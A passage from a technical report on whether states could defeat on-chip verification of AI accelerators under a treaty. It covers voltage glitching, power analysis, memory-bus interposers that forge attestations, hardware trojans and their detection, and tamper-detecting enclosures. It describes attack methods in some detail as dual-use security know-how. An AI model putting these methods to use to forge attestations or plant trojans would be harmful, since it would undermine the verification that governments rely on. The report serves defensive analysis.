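The software's redundancy also had gaps. Muench attacked a restart command that programmers had hardened against faults, but the function behind it relied on its inputs being safe. Hextree's method needed two errors at precise moments, and the team could produce both fairly reliably. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults, and the cost of a laser attack.

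Muench spent several months on his entry and ran into many dead ends. But he was competing for a $20,000 prize, and a state could give the same problem to a full-time team for years.

### What designers can do about faults

Buhren and Krachenfels looked at several defences and found limits to all of them:

- **Voltage monitors** can shut the chip down when they detect a glitch. Nvidia described one in a 2020 patent filing, in which parts of the chip with separate power supplies monitor one another. Buhren and Krachenfels call this promising, but expect that some glitches could escape any particular detector.
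- **Authenticated commands** would stop an attacker from sending false instructions to the voltage regulator on the board. He could replace the regulator instead.
- **A regulator inside the chip** would be harder to reach, but would not stop electromagnetic pulses.
- **Redundant checks** in software make the processor test important conditions twice and confirm that it has followed the right sequence of steps. They work against more than one kind of fault, but they take time, and no existing model covers every fault that could occur.

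Another approach is to accept that the attacker may run his own code and make sure he gains nothing by it. Buhren and Krachenfels suggest deriving the attestation key from a fingerprint of the firmware rather than from its stated version number. Hostile firmware would have a different fingerprint, so the key derived from it would be useless. But each genuine update would also change the key, so under a treaty the counterpart would have to register the chip again.

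Fault attacks also raise a problem for Petrie's proposal to scatter thousands of licence-checking blocks across an accelerator. An ion beam has to edit the blocks one at a time, but a voltage glitch could reach many of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each glitch had a 0.1% chance of making any given block accept an invalid licence, and that the block then stayed open. After 693 glitches about half the blocks would be open, since 1 − 0.999<sup>693</sup> is about 0.5. A designer could prevent this by resetting every block's allowance to zero whenever the chip detects a glitch, but the defence would depend on the detectors. Nobody appears to have tested the design against faults.

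The meters need protection too. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic on its links. They would be the cheapest basis for a verification block, but he considers them the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. An attacker who uses a fault to get his own firmware accepted might be able to alter the readings without learning the device key.

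### Power use and emissions

A circuit uses slightly different amounts of power depending on the data it handles, and its wires give off corresponding electromagnetic signals. One measurement may reveal very little, so the attacker records many. He guesses a small part of the key, predicts how the power use would vary if the guess were right, and compares that prediction with the recordings. He can work out the rest of the key the same way. This method, called differential power analysis, does not require causing an error in the chip and may leave no mark on it.

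A verification block is vulnerable mainly when it signs. It has to use the same device key for every report, and in the simplest scheme anyone can send it a random number to sign. The host state could therefore request as many signatures as it needs for its measurements. A designer could have the block answer only requests that the counterpart has signed, and limit how often it answers. This would slow data collection, but a state that holds the chip for years could still collect a lot.

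An accelerator at full load draws so much power that the signal from a small block would be hard to pick out. This is a weak defence, because the host state decides what the accelerator runs and can leave it idle while the block signs.

The standard countermeasure is masking. The circuit splits each secret value into random pieces and computes on them separately, so that no single piece reveals the secret. The attacker has to combine the leakage from all the pieces, which usually takes many more measurements. Using more pieces makes the attack harder but takes up more area and time. Masking also requires a reliable source of random numbers on the chip.

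Designers sometimes add random delays so that an attacker cannot tell when a sensitive operation will happen. When Hextree tested the RP2350, it found that it could detect these delays through a side channel. An attacker could therefore use a side channel to time a fault, so designers have to consider side-channel and fault attacks together. Raspberry Pi later developed encryption software for the chip with protection against power analysis, and set a second public challenge to break it, with a deadline it has since extended.

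### Devices on the memory bus

Most of a server's data sits in memory modules outside the processor. Intel (SGX and TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) offer trusted execution environments (TEEs), which keep a customer's data encrypted in these modules and attest to what software is running. An attacker can insert a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot to observe or redirect the traffic. Researchers call this board an interposer, but it is unrelated to the wiring layer of the same name inside an accelerator's package.

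Memory encryption does not hide everything from such a device. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn a program's patterns of memory use from the unencrypted addresses. The equipment, which published estimates put at around $170,000, seemed too expensive for most attackers at the time.

In 2025 three attacks brought the price down sharply.

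| Attack | Memory and protection attacked | Cost of hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4; SGX and SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4; SGX | Under $1,000 | A key that forges Intel attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | A key that forges Intel attestations, and signing keys from inside an AMD-protected environment |

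Battering RAM, an interposer from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, behaves normally while the server starts and runs its checks. Later the attacker flips a switch, and the device silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replay an old copy, its developers told The Hacker News (2025). Intel says that on SGX the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to protected memory. The same team had attacked memory addressing by other means in 2024, and KU Leuven says the fixes Intel and AMD made in response did not stop the new device.

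WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, intercepts data without changing it. Its developers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. On the test version of one, they used a forged attestation to join as a trusted machine and received the network's secret seed.

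In *TEE.fail*, the same group (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the attack to current DDR5 memory. They built their interposer with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, a machine that captures digital signals. They also had to modify the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory channel they could observe. That requirement would seriously hinder a burglar but not a host state, which already controls the software on its own servers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes about three minutes.

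WireTap and TEE.fail both exploit deterministic encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an eavesdropper can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. When Intel's software signs an attestation, it works through a secret number piece by piece, using each piece to look up an entry in a table. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted entries, watched which ones the software fetched, and reconstructed the number. This let them recover the signing key from a single signature. The machine had Intel's highest trust status, which means its security updates were current.

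They also attacked AMD's newest protection, which hides encrypted memory from the software that manages the server but not from someone connected to the memory bus. They extracted signing keys from a program running inside the protected environment.

### What TEE.fail showed about Nvidia

Chuang and colleagues ran workloads without any TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation, all without attacking an Nvidia chip. A server for confidential AI work produces one attestation for its main processor and another for its accelerator. According to Intel's documentation, its attestation service collects the two sets of evidence independently. Once the researchers could forge the processor's attestation, they could combine it with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer and present both as their own.

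TEE.fail did not extract an accelerator's device key, change its firmware or read its memory. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory is inside the package, where a device built for a memory slot can't reach it. No published attack seems to have taken a device key from a data-centre accelerator by fault injection or a side channel. How well accelerators resist such attacks is largely unknown, because there is no public record of a serious attempt that failed.

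The substitution matters most for verification blocks that are separate from the accelerator. If a block on the die reports only on that die, and the counterpart has recorded the block's key, the host state gains little by presenting the report from somewhere else. But a block on a network card reports on a separate accelerator, on the assumption that the two are connected. The host state could connect the card to an idle accelerator and run the forbidden work on another one.

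### The vendors' answer

Neither Intel nor AMD treated TEE.fail as a flaw it had to fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". According to SecurityWeek, both companies had given the same reason after Battering RAM, when Intel also urged customers to protect their machines physically.

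Petrie and Aarne had noted before the attack that Nvidia did not promise this kind of protection either. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, writes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

Goodin (2025) reported in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that all three vendors assure customers their data will stay protected even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. But the vendors design their products on the assumption that customers can trust the company running the data centre to keep intruders away from the machines. Under a treaty the host state runs the data centre, so a counterpart that relied on these products would be using them in a situation their makers exclude.

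### Protecting memory and tying a report to its machine

Stronger memory encryption could stop these bus attacks. It would have to encrypt the same data differently on each write, and include an integrity check to detect altered data and a freshness check to detect old copies that an attacker has put back. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had such protections but supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel gave them up on servers to support a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

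A verification block can largely avoid this trade-off because it needs little memory. It has to store only a key, some firmware and a few counters, which a designer can keep on the die. This works only if the block never places secrets in the server's main memory. On-chip memory also protects only against bus attacks. The AMD Secure Processor had its own, and attackers still extracted its keys by glitching the chip.

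Preventing substitution requires a different remedy, such as binding each report to one machine. The main processor and the accelerator could each sign a statement that includes the other's identity. But a host state with the processor's key could forge the processor's statement, so the binding depends on both signing keys staying secret.

After TEE.fail, some blockchain projects began accepting only processors they knew were in secure data centres, or checking that a machine belonged to a trusted cloud provider. A treaty could copy the first method by registering every chip. Checking the provider would not help the counterpart, because the host state controls the building.

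Nvidia says its Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing to a whole rack, including the links between processors. Encrypting those links should make it harder to read or change traffic between accelerators. It would not stop a glitch inside a processor, and an attacker who stole the keys that identify a processor might be able to impersonate it on the link. Encryption could also hinder verification, because a monitoring device on the link would capture only encrypted data unless the agreement provided a key.

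Defences against physical attack also do not help if software can reach the same secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only way to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Epyc Milan processors, the newest generation covered by the 2021 glitch attack. The attackers exploited a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware to run their own code there, then used weak access controls to read the secret from the chip's fuses. A host state could run such an attack on a whole data centre without opening any servers. AMD can change its firmware but not a fixed secret in the fuses, so an update would not by itself make a chip trustworthy again once an attacker has copied that secret.

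## Could a state plant a flaw before the chip is delivered?

A host state that can reach a chip during design or manufacture can plant a weakness in it, instead of having to find one in the finished chip. Engineers call a malicious change made before delivery a hardware trojan. Its main attraction for a state is scale. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) prints every chip of a type from one set of masks, the patterned plates that define the circuits, so one change to the masks reaches every chip. An attacker with an ion beam or a glitching kit has to work on each chip separately.

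### Cheating, spying and sabotage

A host state would want a trojan that helps it cheat. The trojan might make a meter undercount, make the device key easy to guess, or lift a limit when the chip receives a secret sequence of data. The supplier state, where the chip's designer or foundry is based, might have other aims, such as copying a rival's model weights or shutting down its accelerators in a crisis. Petrie and Aarne set a separate requirement for each case: a verification block must have no intentional flaw that would let insiders get around the rules, and no backdoor for surveillance or control. The counterpart has most reason to fear the flaw, and the host state the backdoor.

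The opportunity depends on whose companies make the chips. Suppose China is the host state and uses Nvidia accelerators, which an American company designs and a Taiwanese company manufactures. To weaken the block, China would need a spy or a hacker inside a foreign company, while the US government could pressure Nvidia directly. If China uses accelerators from its own companies, it can arrange the flaw with them without the United States seeing. The United States could do the same with chips meant for American data centres. A treaty between the two would have to guard against the supplier in some chips and the host in others.

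### From licensed design to delivery

Trojans are mostly a risk during design and manufacturing, while side-channel attacks are mostly a risk once a chip is in use, according to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025). The table shows an accelerator's path through design and manufacturing.

| Stage | Who could interfere | Chips affected | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
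| Licensed designs | The firm that sells a ready-made circuit, or a spy inside it | Every chip that includes the circuit | Review and formal verification of the source design |
| Chip design and design software | An employee with access to the files, or the software's maker | Every chip of that design, and possibly other companies' designs | Independent tools that compare each design step with the one before |
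| Layout files and masks | Anyone who can alter the files on their way to the masks | Every chip from that mask set | Images of sample chips, compared with the designer's own layout |
| Foundry | A process engineer, or the foundry as a whole | Anything from a few wafers to the whole output | The same images, plus methods that show chemical changes in the silicon |
| Packaging | The packaging company | Selected packages or batches | X-rays and comparison with a reference package |
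| Testing and key loading | Whoever runs the test machines | Every chip that passes through them | Keys that the chip generates itself, with both parties watching |
| Shipping and installation | Couriers, customs officers, intelligence services | Selected shipments | Seals, attestation and inspection on arrival |

Chip designers license many circuits, such as memory controllers, from specialist firms. An industry expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* says there is little transparency about how secure these circuits are. The designer's own staff are another risk. *LLM for SoC Security* (2023) gives the example of an employee with access to the design database who inserts malicious logic. The design software is also a risk, because it translates an engineer's description of a circuit into the layout that goes to the foundry. In *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), the US National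 Security Agency (NSA) lists a modified software suite among the threats to programmable chips. The NSA's guidance on custom chips, released in August 2026, covers 18 categories of threat, including design software and licensed designs, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

Once the layout is finished, an attacker may need only one accomplice. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* describes how one person with access to the files could replace a few small circuits with others from the same library, which the foundry would then print as part of its usual process. Moving production to a friendly country would not remove this risk. Hicks, a researcher quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, points out that a domestic foundry can have spies too.

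A foundry could limit the number of altered chips by altering only certain wafers. A wafer holds only about 60 dies the size of Nvidia's H100, so an attacker could target one customer's order. At the packaging stage, the main danger is an added or swapped component. A verification block in a separate chiplet could be swapped at this stage, but one on the accelerator's die could not.

If a machine at the factory loads each device key into its chip during testing, the operator can also keep a copy. A state with those copies could sign false reports for every chip, and inspectors would find nothing wrong with the silicon. Having each chip generate its own key would be safer, although a trojan can undermine that too.

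Buyers have some protection against interference during shipping. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes locking a machine's start-up until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. Under a treaty the customer is the host state, so the lock would protect the host against foreign spies but would not protect the counterpart against the host. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories from the most capable states, also calls for inspecting components, testing for counterfeits and vetting suppliers.

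Many of these checks rely on one company catching another's changes, so they fail if the companies collude. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German supply-chain study, devotes a chapter to the case in which both the design house and the foundry are untrusted. The counterpart has to assume this case applies when a host state makes its own accelerators.

### How small can a trojan be?

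A trojan can alter existing transistors without adding anything to the circuit. Foundries mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how each transistor conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors could fix their output at 0 or 1. The wires and the shapes of the transistors stayed the same, so ordinary microscope images would look normal.

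Becker and colleagues' main example was the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It produces 128-bit numbers, which an outsider should be unable to guess. With the altered transistors, an attacker who knew the change would have to guess only 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities. The output would still pass Intel's built-in self-test and standard statistical tests. The researchers worked from Intel's published description and did not manufacture an altered processor.

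The same change would be very useful against a verification block that generates its own device key. The host state could try every possible random number until it found the one that gave a chip's public key, and it would never have to open the chip. The counterpart has one cheap check, because it registers all the public keys. If a million chips drew their keys from the same 4.3 billion possibilities, it should find about 116 pairs of chips with the same key:

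1,000,000<sup>2</sup> ÷ (2 × 2<sup>32</sup>) ≈ 116

But a careful attacker could leave 64 bits random. Repeats would then be extremely unlikely, and a state with a large data centre could probably still search all the possibilities. The two parties could make this attack harder by combining random numbers from several sources. Petrie suggests this for the numbers that his licence-checking blocks generate.

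A trojan can also stay inactive until someone triggers it. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues describe one they built using a capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected to a wire in the processor. Each time the wire switches, the capacitor gains a little charge, which leaks away between switches. Ordinary programs switch the chosen wire too rarely to fill the capacitor. The attacker runs a program that switches the wire rapidly, and the full capacitor then flips a bit that gives the program complete control of the processor.

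The A2 hardware trojan can be as small as a single logic gate. Yang and colleagues had a processor manufactured with the trojan inside, and the attack worked. Tests of the chip's normal functions are unlikely to find it, because the tester would have to run the right sequence of operations by chance. If a host state had such a trojan in its accelerators, the meters could pass every acceptance test and then stop counting when a particular program ran.

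*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* presents a third method, which uses a foundry's standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble most digital logic. Some cells with opposite functions look almost the same under a microscope, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 along. The researchers took the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor, and swapped three cells in a 65-nanometre version and two in a 28-nanometre version, without moving any wiring. After either change, the processor treated every program as fully privileged. They checked the designs in software but did not have the altered chips made.

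These two-cell and three-cell trojans are always active, so an engineer who saw an ordinary program read protected memory would discover them. A version with a secret trigger would need many more cells. All three demonstrations come from researchers, and HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* notes that no practical case of a hardware trojan has been conclusively documented. The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, because a successful trojan would be hard to find and whoever found it might have reasons to keep quiet.

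### The search for planted changes in four chips

The best public test of detection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). It used four chips, each from a different process generation. One team made small changes to copies of the chips' layouts, so that each chip differed from its altered layout in places only that team knew. The other team removed material from the back of the chips, photographed them with a scanning electron microscope and used software to compare every cell with the altered layout.

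*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* lists the results for swapped cells and compares them with those from a newer detection method run on the same images.

| Process generation | Swaps planted | Found in 2023 | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 6 | 6 | 0 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nanometres | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
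| 40 nanometres | 6 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nanometres | 6 | 3 | 3 | 343 | 91 |

In 2023 the defenders found 21 of 24 swaps, with 496 false alarms. Counting other kinds of change, they found 37 of 40. A false alarm requires an analyst to take a second look, so a few hundred are tolerable. The misses are more worrying. The defenders found three of the six swaps at 28 nanometres, but six are too few for a reliable rate, and the result is statistically compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

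The 2026 method found all 24 swaps. It uses the positions of vias, the small vertical connections in each cell, to check whether another cell in the library would fit the image better. It raised many false alarms at 65 nanometres because bright spots in those images resembled vias. The computing ran on a laptop, and manual review took two to four hours per chip.

But the 2023 team had not looked for the most deceptive swaps. The later researchers compared all the cells in each library and found pairs with different functions but identical via patterns: five at 28 nanometres, one each at 40 and 90, and none at 65. An attacker who used these pairs could defeat the newer method too. Sharper images would not necessarily help, because the cells themselves are nearly the same.

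The researchers also found that if the designer avoids cells that have a look-alike, any swap that introduces one will stand out. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An agreement could easily require this for a verification block.

No public test appears to have repeated this on a chip as advanced as current AI accelerators, which are made with 5-nanometre-class or smaller processes. The 2026 researchers expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, but their evidence comes from only one 28-nanometre library. X-ray imaging can avoid grinding a chip down, but high resolution requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. In 2024 a Swiss-led team used one to see details of about 4 nanometres in a commercial 7-nanometre chip. The team imaged only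 a tiny piece cut from the chip, which is far from checking a whole die for trojans.

### What states have already done

States have sold one another rigged security equipment for decades. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, supplied encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020 Greg Miller of the *Washington Post*, working with German and Swiss broadcasters, revealed that the US Central Intelligence Agency and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the encryption weakened in many of its machines so that they could read the messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

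The weakness in Crypto AG's machines was in the encryption method and did not require a hidden change to a chip. The case is still close to what a treaty would face, because the buyers were governments with their own intelligence services, buying the product specifically for security. Some of them became suspicious, but many kept using the machines.

Intelligence agencies have also altered equipment on its way to the customer. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal NSA document describing how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed surveillance implants, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed them opening a Cisco box. Interception reached only selected customers, but it needed no help from the manufacturer. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama that such operations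 would undermine trust in American technology.

Both cases concern spying by a supplier or by someone along the delivery route. There is no comparable public case of a host state planting a flaw in its own chips to deceive an inspector, but no state has yet had chips with on-chip verification to cheat with. The cases show that states will spend money and take diplomatic risks to control other people's security hardware.

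Suspicion alone can keep a buyer away. In July 2025, shortly after the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 accelerator to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

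Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. In a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, it argued that building them in would be dangerous for everyone. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for government officials to read private data (CNAS, 2024). Still, in August, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to stop work on it.

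China also wants to promote its own chipmakers, so security may not have been the only reason for its warnings. Even so, American proposals for a fairly simple location check gave the regulator grounds to distrust a chip that, according to its maker, had no such feature. An on-chip verification block really would report to a foreign power, so the host state would have good reason to demand proof, beyond the manufacturer's word, that the block reports only what the treaty allows.

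### Checking the design

Publishing the block's design would let engineers from both states examine it. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing only the block, because Nvidia and its competitors are unlikely to publish the rest of an accelerator. The best-known precedent is OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design whose openness has made outside testing easier. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes a German laboratory's side-channel, laser and electromagnetic attacks on engineering samples and production chips. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) reports that another group traced how secret data moves through the component that controls OpenTitan's permanent memory.

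Formal verification can go further than review or testing. Engineers state a property, such as "the device key never reaches an output", and software tries to prove that it holds for every possible input. A trojan with a rare trigger can escape a million tests but not a correct proof that covers the trigger. However, someone has to think of the right properties. For example, a proof that the key stays inside the chip would not reveal that the key is easy to guess.

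AI models can help with this work. *LLM for SoC Security* estimates that verification takes more than 70% of the time and resources in chip design. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model and public databases of known weaknesses to identify the parts of a chip that need protection and write the corresponding checks. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tried a similar process on a module of NVDLA, an open-source Nvidia accelerator that is smaller than the company's data-centre GPUs. The module passes configuration commands to other parts of the accelerator.

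The AI system identified a missing permission check and wrote tests for it. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 commands the tests sent. It forwarded 30 to working parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender was authorised, and the other one went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that real products are vulnerable, because the surrounding chip may block unauthorised commands first.

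This was an omission in a public design, and nobody had tried to hide it. A trojan that a state has disguised is likely to be harder to find, and attackers can use AI too. Gohil and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to create trojans that evaded existing detection methods. Hasan and colleagues insist that engineers confirm an AI system's findings through simulation or formal proof. The main benefit for a treaty may be that each state could check the published design with its own models instead of relying on the other's experts. These checks would not show whether the foundry had built the design faithfully.

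### Checking the silicon

Split manufacturing can limit what a foundry can do by hiding part of the design from it. One foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a second, more trusted one adds the upper wires, so the first doesn't know exactly what each transistor does. This works poorly with an open design, because the first foundry could look up the missing connections. It is also difficult for the most advanced chips, because very few companies can make them and the second foundry would have to align its wires with the first one's to within nanometres.

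Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room by filling empty space on the die or, as in *T-TER* (2019), arranging the wiring so that attaching something like A2 to an important wire would leave evidence. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested the layout defences of the time on more than 60 layouts against four trojans. Every defence left openings, and some were totally ineffective.

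Extra circuits slightly change a chip's power use, so electrical measurements can check for a trojan without destroying the chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that these measurements typically can't detect a trojan more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the design around it. In an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, even measurements at the more sensitive end of that range would miss a trojan with fewer than 8 million transistors. Designers could build trojan detectors into the chip, but the foundry could alter those too.

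Putting the verification block on the same mask as the accelerator makes it harder to divert chips before they get a block, but it does not stop anyone from altering the mask. In Petrie's design, for example, an attacker could alter the mask to add a second public key. The host state could then sign its own operating licences, and the chip would still accept genuine ones.

When chips share a mask, inspectors can find a change that affects all of them by examining a few. The counterpart would still have to choose those chips from the host's data centres, since a foundry could use a second, altered mask set for one customer. The number of chips it needs depends on the statistics of random sampling. The laboratory would destroy each sample, which is a minor expense for a state.

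Imaging can also miss flaws. Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that an electron microscope could reveal dopant changes of the kind Becker's team had proposed, but doing this across a whole die would be slow and expensive. *Two Countermeasures* cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which such a method needs, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Imaging also only checks whether a chip matches its layout, so it would miss a trojan that the designer put in the layout.

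*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Oxford Martin School, considers threats from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. Because chip companies guard their methods closely, it also proposes neutral inspection bodies and ways to share evidence without revealing trade secrets. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, is more optimistic and calls a verifiable supply chain "within reach" because researchers have already developed pieces of one. No one appears to have put those pieces together for an advanced accelerator.

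The parties could make inspection easier by building the block as a separate chip on an older process. At 40 or 65 nanometres, defenders found every swap in the 2023 test, and a designer could exclude the known look-alikes. But Petrie and Aarne warn that adding a separate chip after manufacture may require extra supply-chain security. The parties would have to choose between a block they can inspect thoroughly and one the host state cannot easily remove, unless they adopt a scheme that needs no mutually trusted chip.

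## Can a tamper-detecting enclosure keep a state away from the chip?

A secure enclosure is a physical barrier around a chip, board or rack that records an intrusion or reacts to it. A host state would have to get through it before using a needle, a laser or most glitching tools on the verification block. An enclosure could also hold a separately made block and its accelerator together, so that the host could not simply unplug the block. Petrie and Aarne's design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) has two main parts, a secure enclosure and an open-source verification block.

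Banks and cloud companies already use enclosures to protect hardware security modules, which are small computers that store and use cryptographic keys. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat and because data-centre staff need to reach them for repairs.

### Meshes that detect a drill

The usual enclosure contains a larger version of the wire mesh that shields some security chips. The mesh's tracks zigzag so close together that a drill would have to cut at least one, and a circuit inside continuously measures their resistance. If a track breaks, the circuit erases the module's keys. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls these resistive meshes the first generation of enclosures. Later designs measure capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring tracks hold at a given voltage. Capacitance depends on the tracks'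 exact shape and spacing, so it can reveal damage that someone has repaired.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) compares two commercial modules. IBM's 4765 has a flexible envelope around the whole circuit board, with four layers of tracks no more than 0.3 millimetres apart. The layout varies between devices, and opaque resin covers everything. HP's much simpler module has two covers clamped to the board, with millimetre-wide tracks that form a single loop.

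Both modules need batteries because the mesh can trigger a response only while the circuit is measuring it. The manufacturer switches the monitoring on at the factory, and the battery must power it through shipping and storage. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost. Cold or vibration in transit can cause a false alarm, so couriers typically carry such modules in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for the 4765.

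### A wall that supplies the key

Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery because it stores no key while the power is off. The key comes from random manufacturing variations in the cover's mesh, which engineers call a physically unclonable function (PUF). Each time the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks for broken or touching tracks in the mesh, measures their capacitances and calculates the key from the results. The device uses this key to decrypt its other secrets. If someone has drilled through the mesh, the measurements change and the circuit can no longer calculate the key.

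The researchers measured 115 covers, each 14 centimetres square, and drilled into several. They derived the key from 128 measurements, each of which provided about 3.5 bits by a conservative estimate. Every bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker has to search.

| Attack | Measurements lost | What the attacker would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | About 80 bits |
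| 5 mm hole, tracks reconnected | 18 | About 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, tracks reconnected | 8 | About 28 bits |

The last row shows the weakness, because a computer can easily search the roughly 200 million possibilities in 28 bits. But the attacker would first have to obtain the other 120 measurements, and the researchers knew of no way to do that through such a small hole. The circuit also makes a second, less precise set of capacitance measurements, which changed clearly in all these attacks and would have raised an alarm before the circuit calculated the key.

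The 5-millimetre attack was easier than a real one would be, because the researchers had opened the target chip's package beforehand, left off its heatsink and reconnected the inner tracks before fitting the cover. They could not try patching a hole with a piece of another cover because they lacked a suitable laser. They expected that trying to remove the cover or probe its tracks would damage it, but did not test this. X-ray images showed the mesh clearly but revealed nothing useful about the key.

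Three covers were also tested at temperatures from −20 to 60 °C before they were potted in resin. Temperature changed the measurements much less than drilling damage had. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* calls the trade-off between sensitivity to attack and tolerance of the environment a dilemma. This trade-off would be worse next to an accelerator, where temperatures rise and fall with the workload.

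Petrie and Aarne point out two further limits. Calculating a PUF key may take seconds, so the enclosure also needs sensors that react within milliseconds. Once calculated, the key is in ordinary registers and wires, where an attacker could read it with a needle or laser. The designer would have to place those parts where nobody could reach them without destroying the PUF.

### Listening for changes with radio

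Meshes are difficult to build around something as large as a server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tried filling the case with radio waves instead. One antenna transmits, and another receives the waves after they bounce off everything inside, so the received signal acts as a fingerprint of the interior. A needle pushed through the lid changes the reflections, and the monitor raises an alarm if the signal differs too much from its reference.

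In an empty metal box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres wide once it was 16 millimetres inside. The researchers then fitted antennas to a working Dell server and had a robot repeatedly insert a needle 1 millimetre wide to a depth of 40 millimetres over ten days, while the server's workload alternated between idle and full. Fans and temperature changes disturbed the signal, so the researchers ignored the frequencies that had varied most during a trial period.

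With a laboratory analyser, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the time of measurement. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. In both cases, the researchers set the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarms in the data.

Those 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well, but the needle could physically enter at 170 positions. The system is also weak near the walls of the case, so the underside of the main circuit board would probably be exposed. More antennas could help, but the designer would have to find the blind spots before the attacker did.

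Staat and colleagues used only metal needles, inserted through holes they had already drilled. They suggest that an attacker might use a plastic probe with a very thin wire or a small metal tip, which would disturb the radio waves less. They did not test such a probe, or an attacker who knew the system and adapted to it. Their analyser also averaged ten readings of about a quarter of a second each, so each measurement took about 2.5 seconds. That might be fast enough to record an intrusion, but it is a long time if the accelerator has to disable itself before the attacker reaches the block.

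### What should happen after an alarm?

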